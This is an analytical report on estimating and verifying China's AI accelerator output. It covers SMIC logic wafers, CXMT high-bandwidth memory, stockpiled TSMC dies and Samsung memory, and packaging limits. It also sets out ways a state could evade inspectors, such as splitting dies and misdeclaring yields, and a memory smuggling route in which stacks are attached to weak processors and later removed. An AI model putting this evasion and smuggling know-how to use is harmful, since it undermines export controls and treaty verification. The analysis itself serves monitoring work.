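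The remainder is also hard to interpret. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Making them all at SMIC would take about 2,700 wafers a month if they were 400 mm² dies, or about 9,500 if they were the older 665 mm² ones. If the line runs 45,000 wafers a month, more than 22,000 are left after subtracting phone chips, the higher Ascend figure and Cambricon's 2,400. Those wafers could be for other customers or for secret accelerators, or SMIC may never have started them, since the 45,000 figure is disputed. A verifier who treated the whole remainder as a violation would therefore often be wrong.

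Several errors affect the phone count itself:

- **Inventories.** Shipments show when Huawei sold a phone, and SMIC may have made its processor much earlier. Moving 1,000 wafers a month costs 3.9 million phone chips over a year. At 40 million phones a year, a stock worth five weeks of sales would cover the loss. An analyst could look for such a stock by buying phones throughout the year and reading the date codes on their chips.
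- **Designs made abroad.** Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has its server processors and some of its network switches made at TSMC through shell companies. TMTPost claims that SMIC makes all of Huawei's server processors. An analyst who follows the wrong source will subtract wafers that SMIC never used, or fail to subtract ones that it did.
- **Chips with several uses.** A phone processor can also go into a tablet, so handset shipments may understate how many SMIC made. Chips for cars and servers have no shipment count as good as the one for phones.

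A change in Huawei's phone chips will soon make it harder to convert between phones and wafers. Epoch AI expects the 2026 Kirin to use LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking two layers of logic. If each layer were as large as the current die and Huawei could discard bad dies before bonding, a wafer would supply about 160 phones instead of 321. If Huawei bonded whole wafers and could not sort the dies, Epoch calculates that only half of the stacks would work, and a wafer would supply about 112 phones. An analyst who missed the change would mistake thousands of phone wafers for accelerator wafers. China could also exploit the change by claiming that wafers used for accelerators had gone into stacked phone chips.

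Subtracting the wafers used for phone chips from a line's total capacity is more useful for checking whether existing estimates are consistent than for producing a new one. If Huawei made 60 million phone chips a year at a defect density of 0.40, they would need about 18,800 wafers a month. Epoch's estimate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would require another 6,200, for a total of 25,000. A line with a capacity of 20,000 could not make both, so at least one of the estimates for phone chip output, defect density, Ascend output or line capacity would have to be wrong.

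### Identifying a die inside the fab

An inspector inside the plant can identify the product directly from the size of its die. The fab's computers record the masks used on each batch of wafers, and the masks show the die size. One exposure can cover at most about 850 mm², enough for two Ascend 950 dies or up to six phone dies. The inspector can also check without records by counting the dies on a finished wafer, which holds about 143 Ascend 950 dies or about 459 phone dies. A camera could count them without revealing the circuit.

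Testing provides another check. The tester touches each die through a card of fine needles that match the die's contact pads, and runs a program that exercises the die's circuits. A phone chip's program would have to test its graphics and camera circuits, which an accelerator doesn't need.

Where wafers are sent for packaging also helps distinguish accelerators from phone chips. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes a package in which the memory sits above the processor and connects to it through an organic interposer. Accelerators with HBM usually need a silicon interposer, and Ahmad and Wagner found none in the phone package. A wafer sent to a silicon-interposer line is therefore unlikely to carry current phone chips. Accelerators without HBM weaken this clue, and stacked phone chips will too, because they will also need advanced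 packaging.

A cheating state could defeat the size check by splitting an accelerator into smaller dies. Six dies of 137 mm² have about the same total area as two of 400 mm². Smaller dies also yield better, so a wafer would supply 53 six-die accelerators instead of 25 two-die ones. Links between dies would reduce this gain by taking up silicon, and each extra die would add another chance for packaging to fail. If mounting ruined one die in 20, and one ruined die spoiled the whole package, the figures would be 39 and 23. Splitting would still raise output per wafer, so finding small accelerator dies would not by itself prove an intent to hide them.

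A fab could also print accelerator and phone dies side by side on one wafer and record the batch as phone chips. A designer could declare an accelerator to be a server or car processor, some of which legitimately contain AI circuits. Inspectors would need to choose sample wafers themselves and examine the dies under a microscope. Such an examination can reveal a chip's layout, as when Ahmad and Wagner mapped the processor cores, graphics units and memory of a phone chip they had not designed.

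According to the treaty notes that called the AI chip supply chain easy to monitor, AI chips are also easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI. This is mostly true of a finished accelerator examined in a laboratory. But chips in the logic fab have no HBM yet, because it is added at packaging. Phone chips can also have circuits for matrix multiplication. The Kirin 9030, for example, has an AI unit with cores from Huawei's Ascend family. An inspector would therefore have to determine how much of the die these circuits occupy.

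A treaty could limit the arithmetic rate per square millimetre of silicon, which would stay about the same even if a designer split the chip into smaller ones. The US added a similar limit, on what it calls performance density, to its export controls in 2023. Someone would still have to examine the wafers to apply such a limit. For an observer without access to the fab, the cautious assumption is that any 7nm-class wafer could become an accelerator wafer.

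## Estimating China's output of high-bandwidth memory

SMIC's advanced lines could supply logic for several times as many accelerators as analysts think Huawei makes. Patel et al. and Epoch AI both conclude that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) constrains production instead, so counting China's HBM stacks should give a tighter limit on accelerator output than counting its logic wafers. The stacks are hard to count because the industry is new and may be growing several-fold in a year.

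### How a stack is made

An HBM stack begins as a DRAM wafer. After forming the memory cells, the maker etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between the layers. According to Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, they are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. The maker then glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres and cuts it into dies.

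Next, the maker stacks the DRAM dies, usually eight or 12, on a base die that passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, using heat, pressure and a film between the layers. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method, which is faster and sheds heat better but makes it harder to keep thin dies flat. Another SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), treats CXMT's choice of method as unsettled.

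Makers test dies before stacking them, because one bad die can ruin a stack. If 35 percent of dies worked and makers stacked them untested, only about one in 4,400 eight-die stacks would have no bad dies. Makers also test each finished stack, because grinding and bonding can crack dies that worked earlier.

Outsiders can see little of HBM production, but they can sometimes see a company preparing for it. *Chinese foundry XMC aims to produce HBM memory*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports that XMC's HBM project came to light through an invitation to bid on supplying 16 sets of equipment. Clarke's *CXMT to invest US$2.35 billion in AI memory packaging fab* reports a land contract between CXMT and the local government for a planned HBM packaging plant in Shanghai. Orders for via-etching and bonding machines are also evidence that a company is preparing to make HBM. Orders for grinding machines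 are weaker evidence, because manufacturers thin wafers for many other products. Once the HBM is in an accelerator, a laboratory can open the device, identify the memory's maker and count the layers, but a few samples aren't enough to determine how many stacks the maker produced.

### From wafers to stacks

The calculation resembles the one for logic dies, with an extra stage for stacking:

HBM stacks = HBM wafers × good DRAM dies per wafer ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

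Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's yield for stacks of eight HBM3 dies is about 35 percent for the DRAM dies and 70 percent for stacking, or roughly 25 percent overall. If the die measures 120 mm², about the footprint of a standard HBM3 stack, a wafer holds 528 dies, of which 185 work. Those are enough for 23 stacks, and 16 of these survive bonding and the final test.

Taller stacks are more likely to contain a failed bond. If each layer bonds successfully with probability p, and failures are independent, a stack of n dies works with probability pⁿ. At 98 percent per layer, 85 percent of eight-high stacks work (0.98⁸), compared with 78 percent of 12-high stacks (0.98¹²). A stacking yield of 70 percent at eight layers implies about 95.6 percent per layer, and the same process would yield only 59 percent at 12 layers. Since each 12-high stack also uses four more dies, a wafer would supply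 nine working stacks instead of 16. The actual loss is probably greater, because warping and overheating get worse as stacks grow taller.

A stack count is therefore hard to interpret without the stack height. Nine 12-high stacks are 44 percent fewer than 16 eight-high stacks but hold only about a sixth less memory. Accelerator designers can also choose shorter stacks so that a limited supply of memory equips more chips. Epoch AI infers that the 2026 configuration of the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 950 chip with HBM, has four eight-high stacks, partly because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce stacks of that height.

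Recent evidence on yield is close to Wang and colleagues' figure, but it is unclear which production steps it covers. In late October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited two unnamed people who put the yield of CXMT's newer HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. If CXMT's figure covers the whole process, a wafer supplies 13 to 20 eight-high stacks. If it covers stacking alone, and 35 percent of the DRAM dies work, a wafer supplies only five to seven, so the two interpretations differ by a factor of nearly three.

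### The Chinese producers

CXMT is the only Chinese company with both a substantial HBM programme and its own large DRAM fabs. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* lists three working CXMT fabs, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month. Wang and colleagues estimate CXMT's total at 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 350,000 a year later. They think only about 5,000 of the 265,000 went to HBM.

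CXMT's HBM programme has repeatedly run late. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners, with large-scale production to follow in 2026. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, which is less well sourced, later reported a delay to the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-high HBM3 and might skip to HBM3E. Reuters reported that by late October CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One of Reuters' sources said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

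CXMT's listing on Shanghai's STAR Market in July 2026 gave outsiders much more information about the company, but almost none about HBM. Huang (2026) reports in *CXMT* that the company planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, with 13 billion for DRAM technology upgrades, 7.5 billion for wafer lines and 9 billion for research. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project, or any other mention of HBM, in the prospectus. They also report that ordinary DRAM for computers, servers and phones brought in about 99 percent of revenue in 2025.

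This omission is good evidence that HBM was a very small business for CXMT in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the company's plans, because the HBM investment may not appear in the listed company's accounts. Clarke reports that the money for the Shanghai packaging plant would come from Innotron, which he describes as CXMT's parent company.

XMC has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since February 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line has produced anything. Huawei's role there is also unclear. In 2024 the South China Morning Post cited sources who said that Huawei and XMC were developing HBM together, but Huawei denied it. Epoch AI models XMC's output as one-tenth of CXMT's. That ratio matches the planned size of the two companies' lines at the end of 2026, but it would be too high if XMC's line is still idle.

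The other candidates are further behind. YMTC, a maker of flash memory, produces about 5,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month for research and testing. TrendForce's *China’s NAND Giant YMTC Reportedly Moves into HBM Using TSV* (2025) cited a Reuters report that YMTC was developing through-silicon vias for stacked DRAM. YMTC's third Wuhan fab should reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027, with about half of that output intended for DRAM. SwaySure, a state-backed company in Shenzhen, is still building its DRAM line. Jim Handy, an industry analyst, told Tom's Hardware he doubted that the line's 28nm process could make HBM.

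### Why forecasts for 2026 differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. They thought CXMT would need time to improve its yields and convert its lines.

Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, gave a best guess of 7 million "dies" for all Chinese makers and called it highly uncertain. Their arithmetic works only if the figure refers to stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 70 percent, 7 million stacks are enough for the 600,000 accelerators they state. Seven million dies, at eight dies per stack, would be enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

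Epoch AI's estimate is lower than either. It expects 240,000 accelerators to have Chinese-made HBM in 2026, all of them Ascend 950DTs. These need 960,000 stacks, or 1.2 million if one package in five fails. In Epoch's estimate, Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. CXMT's total would then be about 1.4 million stacks.

Epoch starts from Wang and colleagues' projection of CXMT's HBM wafers: 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It treats each figure as the rate reached at the end of the year and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, so only wafers started by about the end of July 2026 count towards that year's accelerators. Epoch calculates that these two assumptions together cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

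The table shows the effect of each assumption. Its figures are based on 16 stacks per wafer and wafer starts that grow steadily from zero at the start of 2025.

| How the 30,000 figure is read | HBM wafers counted for 2026 | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rate throughout 2026 | 360,000 | 5.8 million |
| Rate reached at the end of 2026 | 210,000 | 3.4 million |
| Rate reached at the end of 2026, with a five-month delay | 106,000 | 1.7 million |

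The assumed number of wafers started early enough to count therefore best explains the gap. With 106,000 wafers, CXMT could reach 7 million stacks only if every die and every bond worked. It would need an overall yield of 50 percent with 210,000 wafers, about twice Wang and colleagues' figure, and 30 percent with 360,000. XMC could not close the gap, since its line would add fewer than 600,000 stacks even at full capacity all year. Grunewald and Akula's article gives neither wafer numbers nor an HBM yield, but 7 million stacks would require either a much earlier ramp than Epoch assumes or both much better yields and a shorter delay.

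Patel and colleagues' figure of 2 million would require about 124,000 wafers, close to the last row of the table. This agreement doesn't independently support Epoch's estimate, because Epoch took its wafer path from the same research firm.

Events in 2026 favour the low forecasts, and even those may prove too high. If CXMT's HBM lines had stayed at 5,000 wafers a month, they would have produced under a million stacks. Tom's Hardware, writing after CXMT's third-quarter results, still judged that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume. However, its description of a Huawei card with the Ascend 950PR chip suggests higher output, because it calls the card's 112 GB of memory HBM. Epoch thinks the chip uses a slower type. If the memory is HBM, the 750,000 chips planned for 2026 would need the equivalent of 3.5 million stacks of 24 GB, from a maker that Huawei hasn't named.

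CXMT's accounts could help to rule out the highest forecast, 7 million stacks. Epoch uses a price of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. At that price, 7 million stacks would bring in about $2.5 billion, or 5 percent of the $50 billion that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to earn in 2026. The 1.7 million stacks in the table's last row would bring in just over 1 percent. If ordinary DRAM again makes up 99 percent of revenue, CXMT is unlikely to have sold 7 million stacks. The check fails if another company in the group records the sales, and it can't distinguish 1.7 million stacks from 1 million. It has also become less sensitive, because high DRAM prices have raised CXMT's revenue to about six times its 2025 level, so the same amount of HBM makes up a smaller share.

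Outside estimates of CXMT's HBM output in 2026 are still very uncertain. If between 60,000 and 210,000 wafers counted towards the year's output, and the overall yield was between 15 and 40 percent, CXMT made between 600,000 and 5.5 million eight-high stacks. Treating the wafer and yield ranges as independent 90 percent ranges, as with logic, gives a standard deviation of about 0.48 on the logarithmic scale. A verifier could then reliably detect a breach of an HBM cap only once output was about five times the limit, compared with 3.6 times for logic dies.

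### Counting stacking tools

Total DRAM capacity is much easier to estimate than HBM output, but it is a poor guide to it. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's total capacity to nearly double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028 while its HBM capacity grows twentyfold, raising HBM's share from 2 percent to 20 percent. Even an analyst who knew the total for late 2026 exactly would overestimate HBM output threefold by assuming an HBM share of 15 percent when the true share was 5 percent. At 16 stacks per wafer, each percentage point of the late-2026 total equals about 680,000 stacks a year.

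The share of CXMT's wafers used for HBM depends on prices and politics as well as technology. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary DRAM currently earns CXMT much higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. On commercial grounds alone, CXMT would keep HBM production small. But the Chinese government wants more HBM for AI, and state investors own a large part of the company. If DRAM prices fall or Beijing insists, CXMT could move wafers to HBM without building a new fab that satellite images could reveal.

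Turning DRAM into HBM requires machines for making vias, thinning wafers and bonding dies. Counting these machines therefore gives a ceiling on CXMT's HBM output that doesn't change with its product mix. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines.

A fab's tools for making through-silicon vias limit how many high-bandwidth memory wafers it can process. XMC's tender asked for 16 sets of equipment for a line that Tom's Hardware reports would process 3,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, CXMT would need 160 sets to process 30,000 wafers a month. The ratio is rough because the tender may not have covered the whole line, but CXMT would find it hard to order that much equipment without any supplier noticing.

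Bonders limit the number of stacks, and there are far fewer of them to find. A machine that bonds one die every ten seconds and runs 80 percent of the time would make about 220,000 good stacks a year, assuming eight dies per stack and a 70 percent stacking yield. Nine such machines could make 2 million stacks a year, and 32 could make 7 million. An analyst who missed one machine would miss enough memory for 55,000 Ascend 950DTs a year, before packaging losses. Bonding speeds vary. Patel and colleagues point out that CXMT can run older bonders more slowly without adding much to its costs, and SK Hynix's method would let each machine handle more dies.

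Comparing the two counts would reveal more than either alone. If a company has bonders for 7 million stacks a year but via tools for only 2 million, it may be preparing to expand, or it may be receiving finished DRAM wafers from another plant. Some tools may also be in storage or working on other products, since makers of image sensors and interposers use vias too. (Export controls cover some of these tools and leave most bonders free, which affects how well trade records capture them.)

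### When packaging firms do the stacking

An analyst who counts bonders only at CXMT will underestimate HBM output if other firms stack the dies. Patel and colleagues report that the packaging contractors JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to add vias to CXMT's HBM wafers and stack the dies. The leading foreign memory makers do this work themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT has made HBM samples with Tongfu, although Tongfu's own filings mention only DRAM and flash packaging.

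Contracting out HBM stacking spreads the tools over more sites and mixes them with tools for other work. JCET and Tongfu also package processors, and some of the same kinds of machine can do both. To estimate output, analysts then have to cover every packaging firm that can stack DRAM and establish how much of each firm's equipment is used for HBM.

If CXMT outsources HBM packaging, wafers or dies have to travel from the fab to the packaging firm, and the two companies have to bill each other. Inspectors could count the shipments and compare CXMT's records with its contractors'. Outsiders would find the shipments harder to follow, because they might only cross a street. Wang and colleagues describe two packaging and testing companies separated from CXMT's Hefei fab by only a street or a wall, one of which earns over 99 percent of its revenue from CXMT. If one of these companies took on HBM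 work, outsiders could learn more from its accounts than from the traffic at its gate.

CXMT's Shanghai plant would again concentrate much of the stacking at one site. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors* gave its planned capacity as 30,000 units a month, with production from mid-2026. The start has since slipped to the end of the year. None of the reports defines a unit. If a unit is a finished stack, the plant would make 360,000 a year, worth about $130 million at $15 per gigabyte, which is very little for an investment of more than $2 billion. If it is a wafer, the plant could produce about 5.8 million stacks a year at current yields, and its capacity would match the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach. The wafer reading is much more plausible, and it would make the plant the most important HBM site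 in China to monitor.

Packaging firms could also help CXMT hide production. If CXMT declared that 35 percent of its HBM dies worked when 50 percent did, it could have an outside firm stack the undeclared working dies, yielding 43 percent more stacks than declared from the same wafers. An inspector who checked only the number of wafers and the declared stacking line would find nothing wrong. To detect the diversion, inspectors would have to retest a sample of the dies CXMT reported as defective or confirm that CXMT had destroyed them.

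## Combining logic, memory and packaging into a bound on finished accelerators

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and a slot on a packaging line, so the scarcest of the three limits how many a country can finish. For one design with HBM, the limit is

N ≤ y × min(L/a, M/b, P)

Here *N* is the number of finished accelerators, *L* is the number of working logic dies available, and *M* is the number of HBM stacks. Each accelerator uses *a* dies and *b* stacks. *P* is the number of packages the packaging lines can start, and *y* is the packaging yield.

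The Ascend 950DT, for example, uses two logic dies and four memory stacks. Suppose Huawei has 3 million dies, 2 million stacks and lines that can start 800,000 packages. The dies are enough for 1.5 million accelerators, but the stacks are enough for only 500,000. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei can finish at most 400,000. Extra dies would not raise this limit. Doubling the stacks would raise it only to 640,000, because packaging would then be the constraint.

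If several designs share the same inputs, the analyst adds up what each design uses and checks the totals against L, M and P. Many mixes of chips may fit within these limits, and a cautious verifier assumes the mix with the most compute. The verifier should also use the high end of the range for each input, because the true output could exceed an estimate based on best guesses.

"Available" includes stocks left over from earlier years and parts bought abroad. Leaving them out can make the bound far too low. If CXMT's HBM wafer starts grew steadily from zero to 5,000 a month during 2025, Chinese-made memory was enough for about 20,000 Ascend 910Cs that year. Huawei made roughly 30 times as many, using foreign memory.

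### Time lags

Wafers take months to become accelerators, so the analyst has to count wafers started months before the accelerators were finished. Epoch AI uses a lag of five months for memory. For logic, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from wafer start to packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. On these figures, accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, and logic from wafers started between May 2025 and April 2026.

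Lags matter most when production is growing fast. If wafer starts grow steadily by a factor of G per year, a lag of τ months divides the year's finished output by G^(τ/12). For a logic line that doubles in a year, an eight-month lag therefore reduces that year's output by 37 percent. Wang and colleagues projected that CXMT's HBM line would grow sixfold in 2026. At that rate, a five-month lag would reduce the year's output by 53 percent.

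Chips still in production are also a stock. If Huawei completes 1.07 million Ascend 950s a year and each takes eight months, the logic for about 710,000 of them is in progress at any time. A treaty that froze wafer starts but let fabs finish existing wafers would allow all of these to be completed. Shortening the cycle to three months would bring forward five months of output, adding about 450,000 chips in one year without starting any extra wafers. Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC may be slow because it has too few advanced scanners or less automation than TSMC, and SMIC could fix either by adding equipment.

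### The dies from TSMC

Huawei's largest known stock of foreign logic dies came from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the dies through Sophgo, which it calls a shell company. The number of dies is consistent with Epoch's figure of roughly $500 million for the purchase. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. To supply 2.9 million dies, each wafer would need to produce 58 good dies out of about 80, a yield of 73 percent, which is plausible for a process as mature as TSMC's 7nm.

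Chips that Huawei had already built revealed the purchase. The Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?* that a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei product in 2024. The US government investigated TSMC and then ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. TechInsights (2025) analysed the package and die of Huawei's older 910B in 2024 and completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025. *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C. The teardowns established who made the dies but could not show how many Huawei had.

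This stock was so large that a count of SMIC's wafers could not have set an upper limit on Huawei's Ascend production. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so these shipments used about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if one package in five failed. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied them all, so an observer who watched every wafer at SMIC and saw no Ascend dies could have wrongly concluded that Huawei was making no Ascends.

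SMIC was also making Ascend dies, probably more than Huawei could use. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Elsewhere in the same article, they say Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends that year with unlimited memory. The two estimates don't match, but both are well above 805,000. When memory is scarce, spare logic dies accumulate in a die bank. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, but unused SMIC dies may have replaced them. Huawei could then turn a large delivery of memory into accelerators in much less time than the eight-month logic cycle.

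### Foreign memory

China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, and Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of them directly to Samsung. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million if one package in five fails.

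SemiAnalysis published these totals in September 2025. The TechInsights teardowns confirmed who had made the memory, but the evidence for the quantity still comes mainly from SemiAnalysis's research. Samsung's sales records could confirm or correct most of the figure, since Samsung sold the stacks to Chinese customers who passed them to Huawei.

The amount of the stock left at the start of 2026 is harder to establish. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the total, or 10.4 million stacks. It then subtracts the memory for about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, these chips would have used 7.6 million stacks. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

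A ten-point error in either Huawei's assumed share of the stacks or the assumed packaging yield changes this remainder by nearly half. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stacks, it had enough left for 150,000 chips, and if it got 90 percent, it had enough for 410,000. Packaging yields of 70 and 90 percent give the same two results.

Smuggling adds to China's stock of HBM, but the evidence for its volume is weak. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips carrying HBM to China. They believe the shipments stopped after they reported them in 2025, based on the distributors' revenue returning to normal. Epoch AI estimates the volume from the distributors' monthly revenue filings. It treats revenue above the usual level as smuggling, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80 percent to Huawei. Epoch calls the result "highly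 speculative".

The price is now a serious problem for this method. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says one unit of HBM3E costs about $4,000, up from several hundred a year earlier. If a unit is a 24 GB stack, that is $167 per gigabyte, 11 times Epoch's price. Excess revenue of $180 million would mean 500,000 stacks at Epoch's price but only 45,000 at the broker's. The distributors may have sold for much less than a street broker charges, so the true number could lie anywhere between the two.

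The same report describes an HBM smuggling route that would not show up in customs statistics. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a chip package can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in data centres. They ship the packages to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and couriers carry them into mainland China. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

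Stan notes criticism that the account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or failure rates. Some official evidence of illegal trade exists, though it isn't specific to HBM. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that South Korean customs had found about $560 million in trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods, including chips. The article also reports that brokers sell surplus stock and memory taken from old Nvidia accelerators. New Ascends can be built with this recycled memory without any fab making a new stack.

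Even a complete record of Huawei's own purchases would miss some of this memory. Stan reports that Huawei told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A verifier would then also have to look for stacks held by Huawei's customers.

### Huawei's output in 2026

The table breaks down Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 by chip and memory source. The last column shows how many stacks Huawei would need if one package in five failed.

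| Chip | Units | Memory | Stacks per chip | Stacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM | 0 | 0 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 8 | 4.3 million |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4 | 1.2 million |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 4 | 0.4 million |
| Total | 1.5 million | | | 5.9 million |

By the calculation above, 280,000 of the 430,000 910Cs use what was left of the stockpile. The other 150,000 are possible because some 910Cs used smuggled memory in 2025, which left more of the stockpile unused. Epoch assigns the old stacks to the 910C because they are too slow for the 950DT and hold only 16 GB each, while even the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24 GB stacks. A verifier should therefore apply the memory limit separately to each type of stack.

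On these figures, monitoring China's memory makers would account for only 16 percent of the accelerators, and counting foreign stacks as well would raise this to half. The other half are 950PRs, which make up about 43 percent of the year's compute in H100-equivalents.

Sources disagree about whether the 950PR's memory, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, is HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* calls it proprietary HBM, whereas TrendForce uses that term for the 950DT's memory, HiZQ 2.0, and presents HiBL as a cheaper alternative to the leading kinds of HBM. Epoch considers the possibility that CXMT designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei. A teardown would show whether the memory consists of stacked dies.

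If the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, as Epoch thinks, the main limits on its production are logic and packaging, not memory. At 128 GB each, 750,000 chips need 96 million GB. An HBM wafer at CXMT's estimated yields supplies about 384 GB, and an ordinary DRAM wafer supplies at least three times as much. Huawei would therefore need about 7,000 ordinary wafers a month, or 2 percent of the capacity Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have at the end of 2026.

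This design choice is the main reason Huawei could exceed an earlier forecast. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory, which Huawei chose for the 950PR, as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. The forecast may still be right about chips with HBM, since Epoch expects 750,000 of them, most using foreign memory.

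### How the limit changes with memory supply

Forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 include 2 million and 7 million stacks. The next table shows how many accelerators each supply could equip if all the stacks went into one type of chip.

| Chinese stacks | Chip | Every package works | 70% of packages work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 910C | 250,000 | 175,000 |
| 2 million | 950DT | 500,000 | 350,000 |
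| 7 million | 910C | 875,000 | 610,000 |
| 7 million | 950DT | 1.75 million | 1.23 million |

The highest result is ten times the lowest. The number of stacks accounts for a factor of 3.5, the choice of chip for a factor of two and the packaging yield for a factor of 1.4. An analyst who counted the stacks perfectly but assumed the wrong chip would get the number of accelerators wrong by a factor of two. The error in compute would be smaller, because a 910C does more arithmetic than a 950DT. Per stack, the 950DT supplies about 28 percent more H100-equivalents.

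Memory use will change again in 2027. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) gives the 960DT up to 288 GB of HBM, which would take 12 stacks of 24 GB or eight of 36 GB. A million stacks would equip 250,000 950DTs but only 83,000 to 125,000 960DTs. unwire.hk also calls the 960PR's planned 192 GB HBM, but the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so Huawei may again be using a slower kind of memory.

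Huawei has also designed an HBM that current methods of counting stacks might miss. According to unwire.hk, the design bonds five whole wafers directly together instead of using the through-silicon vias of mainstream HBM. Counting via-etching tools and die bonders would therefore give no useful limit on how much of this memory could be made. Its maker and yield are not public, and there is no evidence yet that a plant can mass-produce it.

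Logic can limit output even when HBM is scarce. By the earlier subtraction, a 20,000-wafer line that also supplies 40 million phones has enough logic left for 2.9 million Ascend 950s a year at the middle defect density. Huawei could then use all 7 million HBM stacks and still make 750,000 950PRs. At the highest defect density, the line has enough logic left for only 1.3 million Ascend 950s. After making 750,000 950PRs, Huawei would have logic for 550,000 950DTs and could use just 2.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the constraint through 2028, but says its figures are still upper limits on domestic output if logic or packaging runs short first.

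### Packaging as a third check

Packaging capacity is the one input that a country can't stockpile. Huawei can store TSMC dies and Samsung memory stacks for years, but it can't recover the capacity lost when a packaging line sits idle for a month. The packaging lines therefore limit how fast a hidden stock of parts can become accelerators. If Huawei had enough dies and memory for 2 million chips but could finish only 60,000 a month, packaging them all would take almost three years.

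Parts from every source also come together at packaging, so an observer who counted packages would include chips with smuggled memory or foreign dies without needing to know where the parts came from. The count would include the 950PR too, because its two logic dies still have to be joined.

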